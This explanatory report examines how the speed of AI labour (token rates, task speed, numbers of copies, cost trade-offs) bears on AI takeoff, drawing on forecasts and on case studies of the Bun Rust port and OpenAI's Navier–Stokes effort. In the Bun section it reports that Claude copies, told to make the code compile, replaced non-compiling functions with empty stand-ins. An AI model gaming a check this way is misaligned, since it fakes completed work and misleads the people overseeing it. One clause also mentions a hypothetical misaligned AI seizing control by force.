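# How the operating speed of AI labour affects the pace of AI takeoff

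## What does it mean for AI labour to run faster than people?

AI labour is work that AI systems do in place of people, such as writing software, checking a proof or planning an experiment. AI systems may work at a different pace from people. At 30 times human task speed, a task that takes a person a year takes about 12 days. If the task is part of AI research, the result can be used in the next AI system more than eleven months sooner, and that system may be faster or better again. The operating speed of AI systems therefore matters to the debate about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it.

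### Speed, copies and quality

AI labour can exceed human labour in speed, numbers and quality. One copy of an AI model can work faster than one person, many copies can work at the same time, and their work can be better than a person's.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a speed superintelligence as a system that can do "all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", as quoted in the blog post *From HLAI to Superintelligence*. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, and need not be faster than people at other tasks.

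The guide compares AI labour to baking, where a baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. A customer who needs one cake in ten minutes gains nothing from a hundred bakers who each need an hour. The same holds for some intellectual work. In the guide's example, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. Adding workers helps most when they can do parts of a job separately, but dividing the job adds work because they must keep each other informed.

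In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats time as an economic resource that allows events to happen one after another. For example, nobody could have invented the transistor before somebody had discovered electricity and passed the knowledge on. How much this need for sequence favours a few fast workers over many slow ones depends on the job.

Quality is the hardest of the three to quantify. Nobody has a good account of what it would mean for a mind to be thirty times better, so figures like "thirty times" nearly always refer to speed or the number of copies. People who use these figures also tend to assume that quality stays constant, but it may not. If a fast copy makes more mistakes than a person, it will either give wrong answers sooner or, when the mistakes are caught, have to redo some of its work.

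Bostrom thought that each of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually produce the other two, so all three have the same "indirect reach". For example, a large enough population of ordinary minds could eventually design a faster one. He may well be right, but this settles little about takeoff, because the dispute there is over how long such steps would take.

Forecasts often combine all three advantages. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) projects that by the end of 2027 a leading AI company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent system at 50 times human thinking speed. The projection depends on the very rapid progress that the scenario assumes.

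### Thinking speed and task speed

"Thirty times faster" can refer to thinking speed or task speed. Thinking speed is how many words of reasoning an AI copy produces per second, relative to a person. Task speed is the elapsed time a person needs to finish a task divided by the elapsed time the copy needs for the same task.

Dean's figure of 50 times human speed refers to thinking. He equates it with 500 words per second, which implies that a person thinks at 10 words per second. That rate is a convention, because there is no agreed way to count the words in a person's thoughts. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so the same machine would be 200 times as fast as a person speaks.

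The same thinking speed can produce very different task speeds. Suppose a person works 2,000 hours a year, and an AI copy with a thinking speed of 30 runs day and night. If the job is all thinking, and the copy needs as many words for it as the person does, the copy finishes the person's year of work in 67 hours, or just under three days. Its task speed is about 130 rather than 30 because it does not stop for evenings, weekends and holidays. Now suppose the person spent 800 of the 2,000 hours waiting for programs to run, and the programs take just as long for the copy. The copy does the remaining 1,200 hours of work in 40 hours, waits for 800, and finishes after 35 days, so its task speed is about 10.

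How long a copy takes also depends on how many words it writes. If it writes out three times as much reasoning as a person would need, its thinking takes three times as long. But it saves time if it already has in memory what a person would have to look up.

Bostrom's best-known illustrations ignore this difference. They concern a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical computer simulation of a particular human brain. He wrote that at ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and that at a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Four hours at ten thousand times human speed does amount to about four and a half years of uninterrupted thought, but this is enough only if the thesis requires nothing besides thought. The emulation might finish a thesis in pure mathematics that quickly,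 but could hardly do so in a branch of biology where the student has to wait for cells to grow.

The blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes another of his images, which shows this more clearly. If a friend dropped a teacup, it would still fall at its normal speed, so to a mind running ten thousand times faster than normal it would seem to take hours to reach the carpet. (A fall of one metre lasts a little under half a second, so about an hour and a quarter is more accurate.)

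### How a language model works, and why one model can become many workers

Most of the AI systems that now do this kind of work are language models. A language model is a program containing billions of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. Given a text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is the unit of text that the model processes, about three quarters of an English word. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In the basic procedure, an answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 passes through the model, which must happen in order because each pass needs the token from the previous one. Language models produce reasoning, computer code and commands to other programs in this way, so tokens per second is the natural unit of thinking speed. When the output is a command, such as an instruction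 to run a test, the copy of the model that issued it usually has to wait for the result before it can continue, which is one reason task speed falls behind thinking speed.

Training a model uses the same sort of chips as running it but, by the usual rule of thumb, takes about three times as much arithmetic per token. This is because the chips must work out both a prediction for each token and how to adjust every parameter to improve that prediction. So a cluster that spent three months training a model on trillions of tokens could, in principle, process about three times as many by running the model for the next three months.

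No single copy could use that much capacity. At 100 tokens per second, a copy produces fewer than a billion tokens in three months, so generating trillions in that time takes thousands of copies. Extra copies need no further training because they all use the same parameters. In practice, chips generate text less efficiently than they train, and the company will want many of its chips for its next model, so the rule of thumb is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

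A large AI workforce requires many chips as well as a capable model. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, distinguishes the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform from the share that it could fully automate. If AI could perform half of these tasks but the world had only enough chips to run one copy, almost everyone would still be at work. Davidson did not expect the price of computing power to be much of an obstacle. He estimated that renting as much as a human brain might use would cost about $10 an hour. However, he doubted that the comparison with the brain meant much, and he acknowledged that heavy demand for chips could push prices back up.

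### From faster work to takeoff

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) described how machines might speed up their own improvement. He imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

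Good's argument depends on quality, not speed. He considered speed separately, and his view implies that fast components alone do not make a fast thinker. In a remark in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he supposed that computers would come to send pulses perhaps a million times as fast as the brain does, but he still thought that an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel", performing a great many operations at once.

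A faster economy also does not require machines smarter than people. Yudkowsky distinguishes Good's thesis from a general economic speed-up, using the example of economist Robin Hanson's model, in which emulated human brains replace human workers. Nobody in that model is smarter than people are today, and the economy doubles in a matter of months entirely because of the workers' speed and numbers.

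Current versions of Good's argument centre on AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They trace the expectation that AI will outdo every earlier technological revolution to the idea that AI will automate the research that improves AI. Operating speed matters to this argument because it affects how long each round of improvement takes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of one round the generation time and considers it neglected. He finds that growth can run away towards infinity within a finite time only if the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. Faster thinking shortens the thinking part of each round, but a round may also include training runs and experiments, which take time of their own.

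Takeoff can be fast in one sense and slow in another. Davidson uses "capabilities takeoff speed" for how quickly AI systems improve as they collectively approach and pass human intelligence, and "impact takeoff speed" for how quickly their effects on the world go from significant to transformative, on the scale of the industrial revolution. He mainly measures capabilities takeoff by the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. He measures impact takeoff by how long annual economic growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%.

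Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, proposed an older definition that is also based on economic output. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes roughly two decades to double, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would mean far faster growth than any on record.

AI's capabilities can grow faster or slower than its impact. Regulation or caution might keep very capable systems out of most workplaces, and if those barriers gave way only over decades, impact would grow slowly even after a fast takeoff in capabilities. Impact could instead take off faster than capabilities if businesses adopt advanced systems with much less delay than they adopted earlier ones. In Davidson's extreme case, rules prevent AI from having almost any economic effect until a system that does not share human goals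 suddenly takes control by force.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add a stage between when a capability first exists and when society measurably changes, during which organisations deploy it. Language models mostly drafted the report, and researchers then checked it. It notes that the productivity gains from electricity in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software spreads faster than wiring, and the researchers do not expect the same delay for AI.

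In research, too, faster thinking does not always produce equally faster results. Yudkowsky observes that progress in theoretical mathematics depends almost entirely on how fast mathematicians think, whereas astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for the telescope. He suspects that most fields are closer to mathematics, because most laboratories close at night, which they would be unlikely to do if a shortage of equipment were limiting their work. This is suggestive, but it concerns laboratories staffed by people. Equipment that sits idle half the time at human speed could become the main constraint for researchers working thirty times as fast.

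The economy as a whole may be even less responsive. In Davidson's growth model, even an unlimited supply of cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if technology and the stock of buildings and machines stay fixed. Better technology or more machines would raise that limit, but developing the technology and building the machines takes time. The question is therefore how much a given increase in the speed of AI labour would increase the pace of change.

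## How fast do AI systems work now, and what limits them?

The most capable AI models of late 2026 write roughly 55 to 100 tokens per second. In Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, a table of independent measurements, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 97 tokens per second at the end of October. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 83, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 79 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 65. These figures don't cover the newer models that Google and OpenAI had released by late November (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

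At three quarters of a word per token, the range is about 41 to 73 words per second. That is 4 to 7 times human thinking speed, by Dean's convention of 10 words of thought per second, or 16 to 29 times human speaking speed. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a few years ago a model was fast enough if it kept up with a human reader, at about 10 tokens per second.

Some less capable models are much faster. Celeris-1 reached 1,663 tokens per second in the same table, and K2 Horizon reached 681. K2 Horizon scored 18 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, while Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59. Speeds also vary from week to week. About ten days earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* listed K2 Horizon at 1,109 tokens per second.

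Customers can pay for more speed. Anthropic says its *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second from the same model, which would take Opus 5.5 to about 240. The highest claimed speed for a model near the frontier comes from the chipmaker Cerebras. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), a post on the company's website, reports up to 750 tokens per second for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips, at first for selected customers only.

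If Cerebras's figure of 750 tokens per second is right, that model already thinks at about 56 times human speed by Dean's convention, above the 50 times that Dean projected for the end of 2027. However, Dean's projection was for about a million copies of a far more capable system, and the Cerebras figure is a seller's upper limit for a service that few customers can use.

### What sets the token rate

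A model writes its tokens one after another, so its speed depends on how long each one takes. For each token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory. Suppose, for illustration, that a model uses 100 billion parameters per token, each parameter takes up one byte, and a chip can read 8 trillion bytes per second. Reading the parameters then takes 12.5 milliseconds, so one chip can write at most 80 tokens per second for one user, however quickly it does the arithmetic.

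The operator can spread the model over more chips. With eight, each chip reads an eighth of the parameters, which takes about 1.6 milliseconds. But a model computes in a long series of layers, and the chips must exchange partial results before starting the next one. If these exchanges add one millisecond per token, the eight chips write about 390 tokens per second instead of 640. With 64 chips, the reading time falls to 0.2 milliseconds but the exchanges still take at least one, so the rate rises only to about 840, little more than double the rate with eight chips.

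Software can let a large model produce more than one token per pass. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass and keeps those that match what it would have written. This works well only when the text is predictable enough for the small model to guess.

### Why faster answers cost more

Chips must read the model's parameters to write a token, but a single reading can be used to write a token for each of many users. Operators therefore group requests into batches. Each extra request still adds some work, because the chips must also read a stored record of that user's earlier text.

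The table below continues the example with eight chips, assuming each chip costs $3 an hour, each user's record takes up 2 billion bytes, and arithmetic is never the bottleneck.

| Requests in the batch | Milliseconds per token | Tokens per second for each user | Chip cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 390 | $17.29 |
| 16 | 3.1 | 330 | $1.28 |
| 64 | 4.6 | 220 | $0.48 |
| 256 | 10.6 | 95 | $0.28 |

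Cutting the batch from 256 requests to 64 makes each answer 2.3 times as fast and costs 1.7 times as much per token. Cutting it from 16 requests to one makes each answer less than 20% faster and costs more than 13 times as much per token. So an operator can buy a moderate gain in speed quite cheaply, but further gains soon become very expensive.

*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) presents a theoretical model of this trade-off between cost per token and the speed of a single stream of text. Epoch AI reports that, in this model, the time per token grows with the square root of the language model's size, so a model four times as large takes twice as long per token. Speed grows only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read from memory, so a tenfold speedup from bandwidth alone would take a thousand times as much bandwidth. Faster memory by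 itself is therefore unlikely to produce very fast AI workers soon. Smaller models help more, and Epoch AI notes that the main AI companies' models had been getting smaller and cheaper since 2023.

The premium for fast modes has fallen quickly. When Anthropic introduced the option for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Willison (2026), a software developer, noted that it cost six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed. *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode* lists prices only twice the normal rate for that later model. Smaller batches would explain both the speed and the premium, but Anthropic says only that fast mode uses "a faster inference configuration". Prices also include a profit margin, so the fall from six times the normal price to twice may not reflect an equal fall in costs.

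Specialised chips change the trade-off. Cerebras makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer and puts memory right beside the circuits that do the arithmetic, which greatly increases bandwidth. This helps with writing more than with reading, because a model can process all the tokens of a prompt together but has to write its answer in sequence. Cerebras and Nvidia have announced a system in which Nvidia's chips process the prompt and Cerebras's chips generate the answer (*Cerebras and NVIDIA Collaborate to Accelerate Agentic Inference*, a press release carried by Investing News Network).

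Many customers have little reason to pay for speed. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and other work where a person is waiting, and standard speed for long tasks that the model does alone. A company racing to automate its own research might pay for speed on long tasks too, so the speeds that most customers buy today are a poor guide to how fast such a company could run its AI systems.

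### From tokens to finished answers

Token rates leave out most of the time users spend waiting, because leading models write long passages of reasoning before they answer. Developers usually hide this text. In measurements by Artificial Analysis, Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting took 644 seconds to begin its answer and then about five seconds to write 500 tokens. If it reasoned at the same 97 tokens per second, it wrote about 62,000 hidden tokens to produce about 375 words. A person could say 375 words aloud in two and a half minutes, but that time probably wouldn't include as much reasoning.

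The effort setting can matter far more than the token rate, as the following measurements from the same table illustrate.

| Model and effort setting | Tokens per second | Seconds to complete a 500-token answer | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 83 | 110 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 97 | 649 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 80 | 11 | 35 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 79 | 244 | 57 |
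| GPT-6 Astra, low | 58 | 11 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, maximum | 234 | 329 | 36 |

A model that writes tokens faster can still take longer to finish an answer. Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, wrote tokens almost three times as fast as Opus 5.5 at low effort, and the two had nearly the same index score. But Opus finished its answer in a thirtieth of the time because it reasoned much less. The response times and index scores come from separate tests, so the gap may be different on difficult work.

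Models differ less, in relative terms, in how long they take over a long task than in how long they take to begin an answer. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1 took 300 seconds to begin an answer and the older Claude Sonnet 5 took 10, a ratio of 30. For a whole task from the Intelligence Index, the times were 744 and 434 seconds, a ratio of 1.7. The task times include only the time spent writing tokens, not the initial wait or other overhead.

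Long jobs add a further delay, because a model that has been working for hours has a lot of earlier text to process. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* measured how long four models, with reasoning switched off, took to begin answering prompts of different lengths. Each additional stretch of text added more delay than the last for the two GPT-5.6 models, but about the same delay for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.

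Failed attempts add to the time an AI system needs to complete a task. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well models carry out tasks on a computer. In OpenAI's own simulations of response times on this test, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and succeeded 72.6% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and succeeded 65.7% of the time. If someone noticed every failure and restarted the task, with the same chance of success each time, Astra would average about 55 minutes per success and Sol about 114. These averages are optimistic because they assume that noticing a failure takes no time. The results also don't show how fast either model is compared with people.

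### The port of Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives a fuller account of where the time goes in a large software project. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. His first-hand account is detailed, but he has an interest in the result because he created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which develops Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

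Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and at their peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute together. At that pace, the roughly one million lines the port added would have taken 13 hours, or about 5% of the 11 days.

Writing the Rust version of Bun took about two days, and correcting compiler errors took another 12 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. A compiler turns code into a program that can run, and reports an error where parts of the code do not fit together. Most of the remaining time went into making the new version pass Bun's existing tests on six combinations of operating system and processor. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and getting the rest to pass on every platform took roughly four more days.

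Some of the delay was waiting. Sumner had forgotten to pay for faster disk access on the rented machine, and one slow search command could freeze the disk for minutes. Some tests took more than a minute each, and others wrote gigabytes of data or started thousands of processes. The machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

The copies also had to redo work. About two minutes into the first full run, they began to shelve or discard one another's changes because they shared one set of files. Sumner banned the commands responsible, along with all slow commands, and divided the copies among four separate sets of files. Later, when told to make the code compile, the copies replaced functions that did not compile with empty stand-ins. Stopping this took a new instruction and a few hours.

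Review was faster than it would have been in most projects because at least two copies of Claude looked for reasons each change was wrong, and the test suite made about a million checks. Sumner spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude. For most of the 11 days, he read the copies' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong, but he did not read all million lines of code. Without such thorough tests, people would have had to read far more of the code or trust it without reading it.

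The only human baseline is Sumner's own estimate that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year. A year is about 33 times as long as 11 days, but that ratio is not the task speed of a single copy, because it compares dozens of copies with several people. Translation also suits AI unusually well, since the old program specifies almost exactly what the new one should do.

Sumner reports that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has run on the port since a release on 17 June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of it in his own copy of the tool. That release came 34 days after the new code passed its tests on every platform, a wait about three times as long as the translation itself.

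### The Navier–Stokes effort

In mathematics there is no equipment to wait for, so elapsed time should follow thinking speed more closely. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. One is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must continue to do so under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the motion can stop being smooth. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest and, under a smooth outside force, develops a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

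About 10,000 agents worked at the same time in the group that found the proof. Each was a copy of an unreleased model that could run code, read a stored version of the internet and message the rest of its group. The group found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched its first agents, which were working on several problems. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every logical step.

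OpenAI's staff intervened at several points. They gave different groups different versions of the problem, two of which were to prove that the motion stays smooth and two to disprove it. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that result. They also used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others, and they switched to a further trained version of the model when one became available.

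The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem. If 10,000 agents had run for all 88 hours, each would have averaged 41 tokens per second, about half the rate that Artificial Analysis measured for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. The agents may have spent time waiting for code to run or for messages, their model may be slower than GPT-6 Astra, or fewer agents may have been working in the early hours.

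Working at this speed was expensive. OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The effort used about 300 billion tokens across all the problems attempted, which Willison calculated would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million at that price.

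There is no human baseline to compare with the 88 hours. The problem had been open for roughly 90 years, about 9,000 times as long, but that ratio does not show how much faster the agents worked. Nobody worked on the problem continuously for all that time, and the agents could draw on what mathematicians had published during it. OpenAI also had a hint that such problems were within reach. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had solved a version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force, and that rumours about their work prompted OpenAI's attempt. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents did not see that work before its release, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models.

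The proof has passed a computer check, but the September reports do not describe a finished independent review. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* treated the question as resolved. TechSpot reported that mathematicians outside the company would now review the paper, and Plus Magazine said the mathematical world was still checking and digesting the result. The Lean version narrows their task considerably, because if the software accepts it, the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions written into it. Reviewers still have to confirm that these express the problem the Clay Institute set.

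## How much human-equivalent labour do different speeds yield?

About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem at once, but that number alone isn't enough to work out how many mathematicians would have done as much work. Forecasters measure AI work in human-equivalent labour, the number of people working normal hours who would do as much work as a set of AI copies. This number depends on how many copies are running, how fast each one works, how many hours it runs and how good its work is.

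### Copies, speed, hours and quality

The basic relation is a multiplication:

human-equivalent labour = number of copies × task speed × quality

If the copies work as well as people do, quality is 1, and 50,000 copies with a task speed of 30 do the work of 1.5 million people. The formula has no separate term for working hours because task speed over a long job already accounts for the nights and weekends when a person isn't working.

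Many published speeds instead compare hours of work. A copy that does an hour of a person's work in two minutes has an hourly speed of 30. Converting an hourly speed into labour means multiplying it by up to 4.4, the ratio of the 8,760 hours in a year to the roughly 2,000 that a person works. Multiplying a speed that already includes round-the-clock work by 4.4 would count nights and weekends twice, turning the 1.5 million human-equivalents above into 6.6 million.

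Failed tasks lower the quality factor. If copies fail a quarter of their tasks, and every failure is caught without extra labour, 1.5 million human-equivalents become about 1.1 million. Unnoticed errors may do more harm than the completed tasks do good. No multiplier helps if the copies cannot do the task at all. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, beat tens of thousands of people who voted on moves suggested by four world-class players. A count of human-equivalents is meaningful only for tasks that the copies can do about as well as the people in the comparison.

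### One workforce at four speeds

The same amount of labour can come from many slow copies or a few fast ones. Every combination in the table below yields 1.5 million human-equivalents. The speeds already account for round-the-clock work, and quality is 1.

| Copies | Task speed | Time to finish a one-person-year task | Total work per calendar week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500,000 | 1x | a year | about 29,000 person-years |
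| 50,000 | 30x | 12 days | about 29,000 person-years |
| 30,000 | 50x | 7 days | about 29,000 person-years |
| 15,000 | 100x | under 4 days | about 29,000 person-years |

The weekly total, 1.5 million person-years divided by 52, includes unfinished work. Suppose every copy starts its own one-person-year task at the same time. After a week, the 15,000 fastest copies have each finished one task and nearly finished a second, while the 1.5 million copies working at human speed have each done about 2% of their first. Both groups have done the same amount of work, but they may not have made equal progress, because many jobs cannot be divided among more workers.

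### From tokens per second to human speed

Forecasters rarely have measurements of task speed for the systems they write about, so they usually divide the system's tokens per second by an assumed rate of human thought. They disagree about that rate. Dean assumes 10 words per second, and Epoch AI uses 380 words per minute, or 6.3 per second. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, used 100 tokens per minute, or 1.25 words per second, in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of an essay series. He called this a rough order-of-magnitude estimate and invited readers to consider their own internal monologue.

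The next table applies the three rates to Claude Opus 5.5's 97 tokens per second and to 400 tokens per second, the speed used for an estimate in *AI 2027*.

| Assumed human thinking rate | 97 tokens per second | 400 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 words per second | 7x | 30x |
| 380 words per minute | 11x | 47x |
| 100 tokens per minute | 58x | 240x |

Two forecasts of "50 times human speed" could describe machines that differ in speed by a factor of eight. Comparing forecasts in tokens per second avoids this problem.

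*AI 2027* describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that in March 2027 runs 200,000 copies of a model that can do any coding task in AI research. The scenario equates them with 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times as fast. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give the same two numbers for a later system that can do all the work of an AI researcher. They assume that the company has as much computing power as 10 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, and uses 5% of it to run AI researchers. From this and their guesses about the model's size, they arrive at 200,000 copies writing about 400 tokens per second.

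By Dean's convention, 400 tokens per second is 30 times human thinking speed. If each of the 200,000 copies counted as one worker with a task speed of 30, they would supply 6 million human-equivalents. Kokotajlo and Lifland count 50,000 agents at 30x, or 1.5 million human-equivalents, which implies an average of four copies per agent. They define the 30x as task speed and note that an agent may use several copies of the model at once, for example to make parallel attempts and keep the best.

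The ratio of four looks like a judgement rather than a measurement, but data on token use offer a rough check. Four copies together write 1,600 tokens per second. At 30x, an agent has two minutes for a task that takes a person an hour, so its four copies can write 192,000 tokens. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks of that length in tests by METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The estimate therefore requires agents to use about as few tokens as GPT-5 did on the tasks where it used fewer. Without the discount, each copy would have to do an hour's work in 48,000 tokens, about half the low end of GPT-5's range. The discount also assumes that four copies can usefully share a task, since each can write only 48,000 tokens in the two minutes.

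The 1.5 million human-equivalents cover only thinking and coding, because Kokotajlo and Lifland's 30x excludes time spent waiting for experiments. The figure could also be higher, because their definition doesn't specify working hours. If the 30x is an hourly speed and the agents never stop, they supply up to 6.6 million human-equivalents, each as good as the company's best coder. Yet in the scenario, this workforce speeds up algorithmic progress only fourfold.

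Dean forecasts how the workforce would grow during 2027 while the company uses 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers. The last two columns convert his figures at 10 words per second. The final column counts each copy as one worker, without the four-to-one discount or any adjustment for hours.

| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second | Thinking speed | Copies × thinking speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
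| First | 300,000 | 230 | 17x | 5.2 million |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 22x | 8.7 million |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 27x | 13.5 million |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 32x | 19.4 million |

The company's chips for this work become 2.5 times as powerful over the year, and the model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion as research makes it more efficient. Together, the copies generate nearly four times as many tokens per second by the fourth quarter. Dean projects a million copies running at 50 times human speed at the end of the year, though he calls this split between copies and speed a naive speculation. That would equal 50 million human equivalents, more than double his own figure for the fourth quarter.

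### Trading copies for speed

A company with a fixed set of chips could not choose freely among the four workforces described earlier, because chips generate fewer tokens in total when each copy runs faster. Dean calculates two extremes for 1,000 hypothetical 2027 chips, each with the memory bandwidth of 200 H100s, running a 10-trillion-parameter model.

At the slow extreme, every chip runs the whole model and serves as many copies as its memory can hold. The parameters take up 5 trillion bytes, which leaves room for the working records of 440 copies per chip, or 440,000 copies across all the chips. For each token, a chip must read the parameters and all 440 records, about 16 trillion bytes, so each copy writes only 45 tokens per second.

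At the fast extreme, groups of ten chips share the work of running the model, and each group serves only ten copies. This gives 1,000 copies, each writing 1,350 tokens per second.

If humans think at 10 words per second, the slow configuration runs 440,000 copies at 3.4 times human speed, and the fast one runs 1,000 copies at 101 times. Multiplying copies by speed gives about 1.5 million human equivalents in the slow case and 100,000 in the fast one. Making each copy 30 times as fast therefore reduces total labour by more than nine tenths. The real loss would probably be larger, because Dean assumes that communication between the ten chips causes no delay.

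Aschenbrenner made a similar estimate in 2024, in one of the most widely read forecasts of an intelligence explosion at the time. He expected AI companies to have tens of millions of chips for running models by 2027. If each chip cost $1 an hour and tokens were priced like those of GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, the chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. He assumed that a person thinks 6,000 tokens an hour, so this came to roughly 200 million human-equivalents, or 100 million after he set aside half of the chips for experiments. Each human-equivalent works day and night, so 100 million would match about 440 million people working normal hours.

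To convert copies into speed, Aschenbrenner used a rule from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who estimated that an operator can replace k³ copies with one copy that runs k² times as fast. If k is 5, one copy running 25 times as fast replaces 125 copies, so total output falls to a fifth. Aschenbrenner assumed that models already ran at about 5 times human speed, and concluded that a company could instead run about a million copies at about 100 times human speed.

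But a million copies at 100x still amount to 100 million human-equivalents, whereas under the rule four fifths of the labour should have been lost. He seems to have divided 100 million by 125 as though it were the number of copies, when it was the number of human-equivalents. At 5 times human speed, that much labour would take only 20 million copies. Dividing those by 125 leaves 160,000 copies at 125x, or 20 million human-equivalents. Counting speed twice in this way is an easy mistake, and it matters little to his argument, which only requires a very large number.

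Dean's chips lose more total output at higher speed than Steinhardt's rule predicts. Under the rule, a 30-fold gain in speed would cut total output by a factor of about 5.5, but total output at Dean's two extremes differs by a factor of nearly 15.

### From tokens per day to workers

Another approach divides all the tokens a company produces by the number equivalent to a person's working day, without considering the speed of individual copies. In October 2025, Epoch AI used this approach to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI's chips could supply for tasks that AI could already do.

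Epoch AI estimated the supply of tokens from OpenAI's computing capacity and from its usage. OpenAI probably had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for running models, enough for about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. If GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT was sending perhaps 4 billion messages a day of about 4,000 tokens each. Adding a quarter for other software that used OpenAI's models gives 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI's combined estimate had a median of 19 trillion.

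The number of tokens equivalent to a human working day is much less certain. A person who thinks at 380 words per minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, which implies 80 million workers. However, this assumes that one GPT-5 token is equivalent to one token of human thought. In METR's tests, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens per hour of human work, or 800,000 to 8 million per working day, which implies between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

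Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It kept both methods because the ratio of machine tokens to human tokens for the same work varies so much by task. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thoughts would fill, but it needed 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person on METR's tasks.

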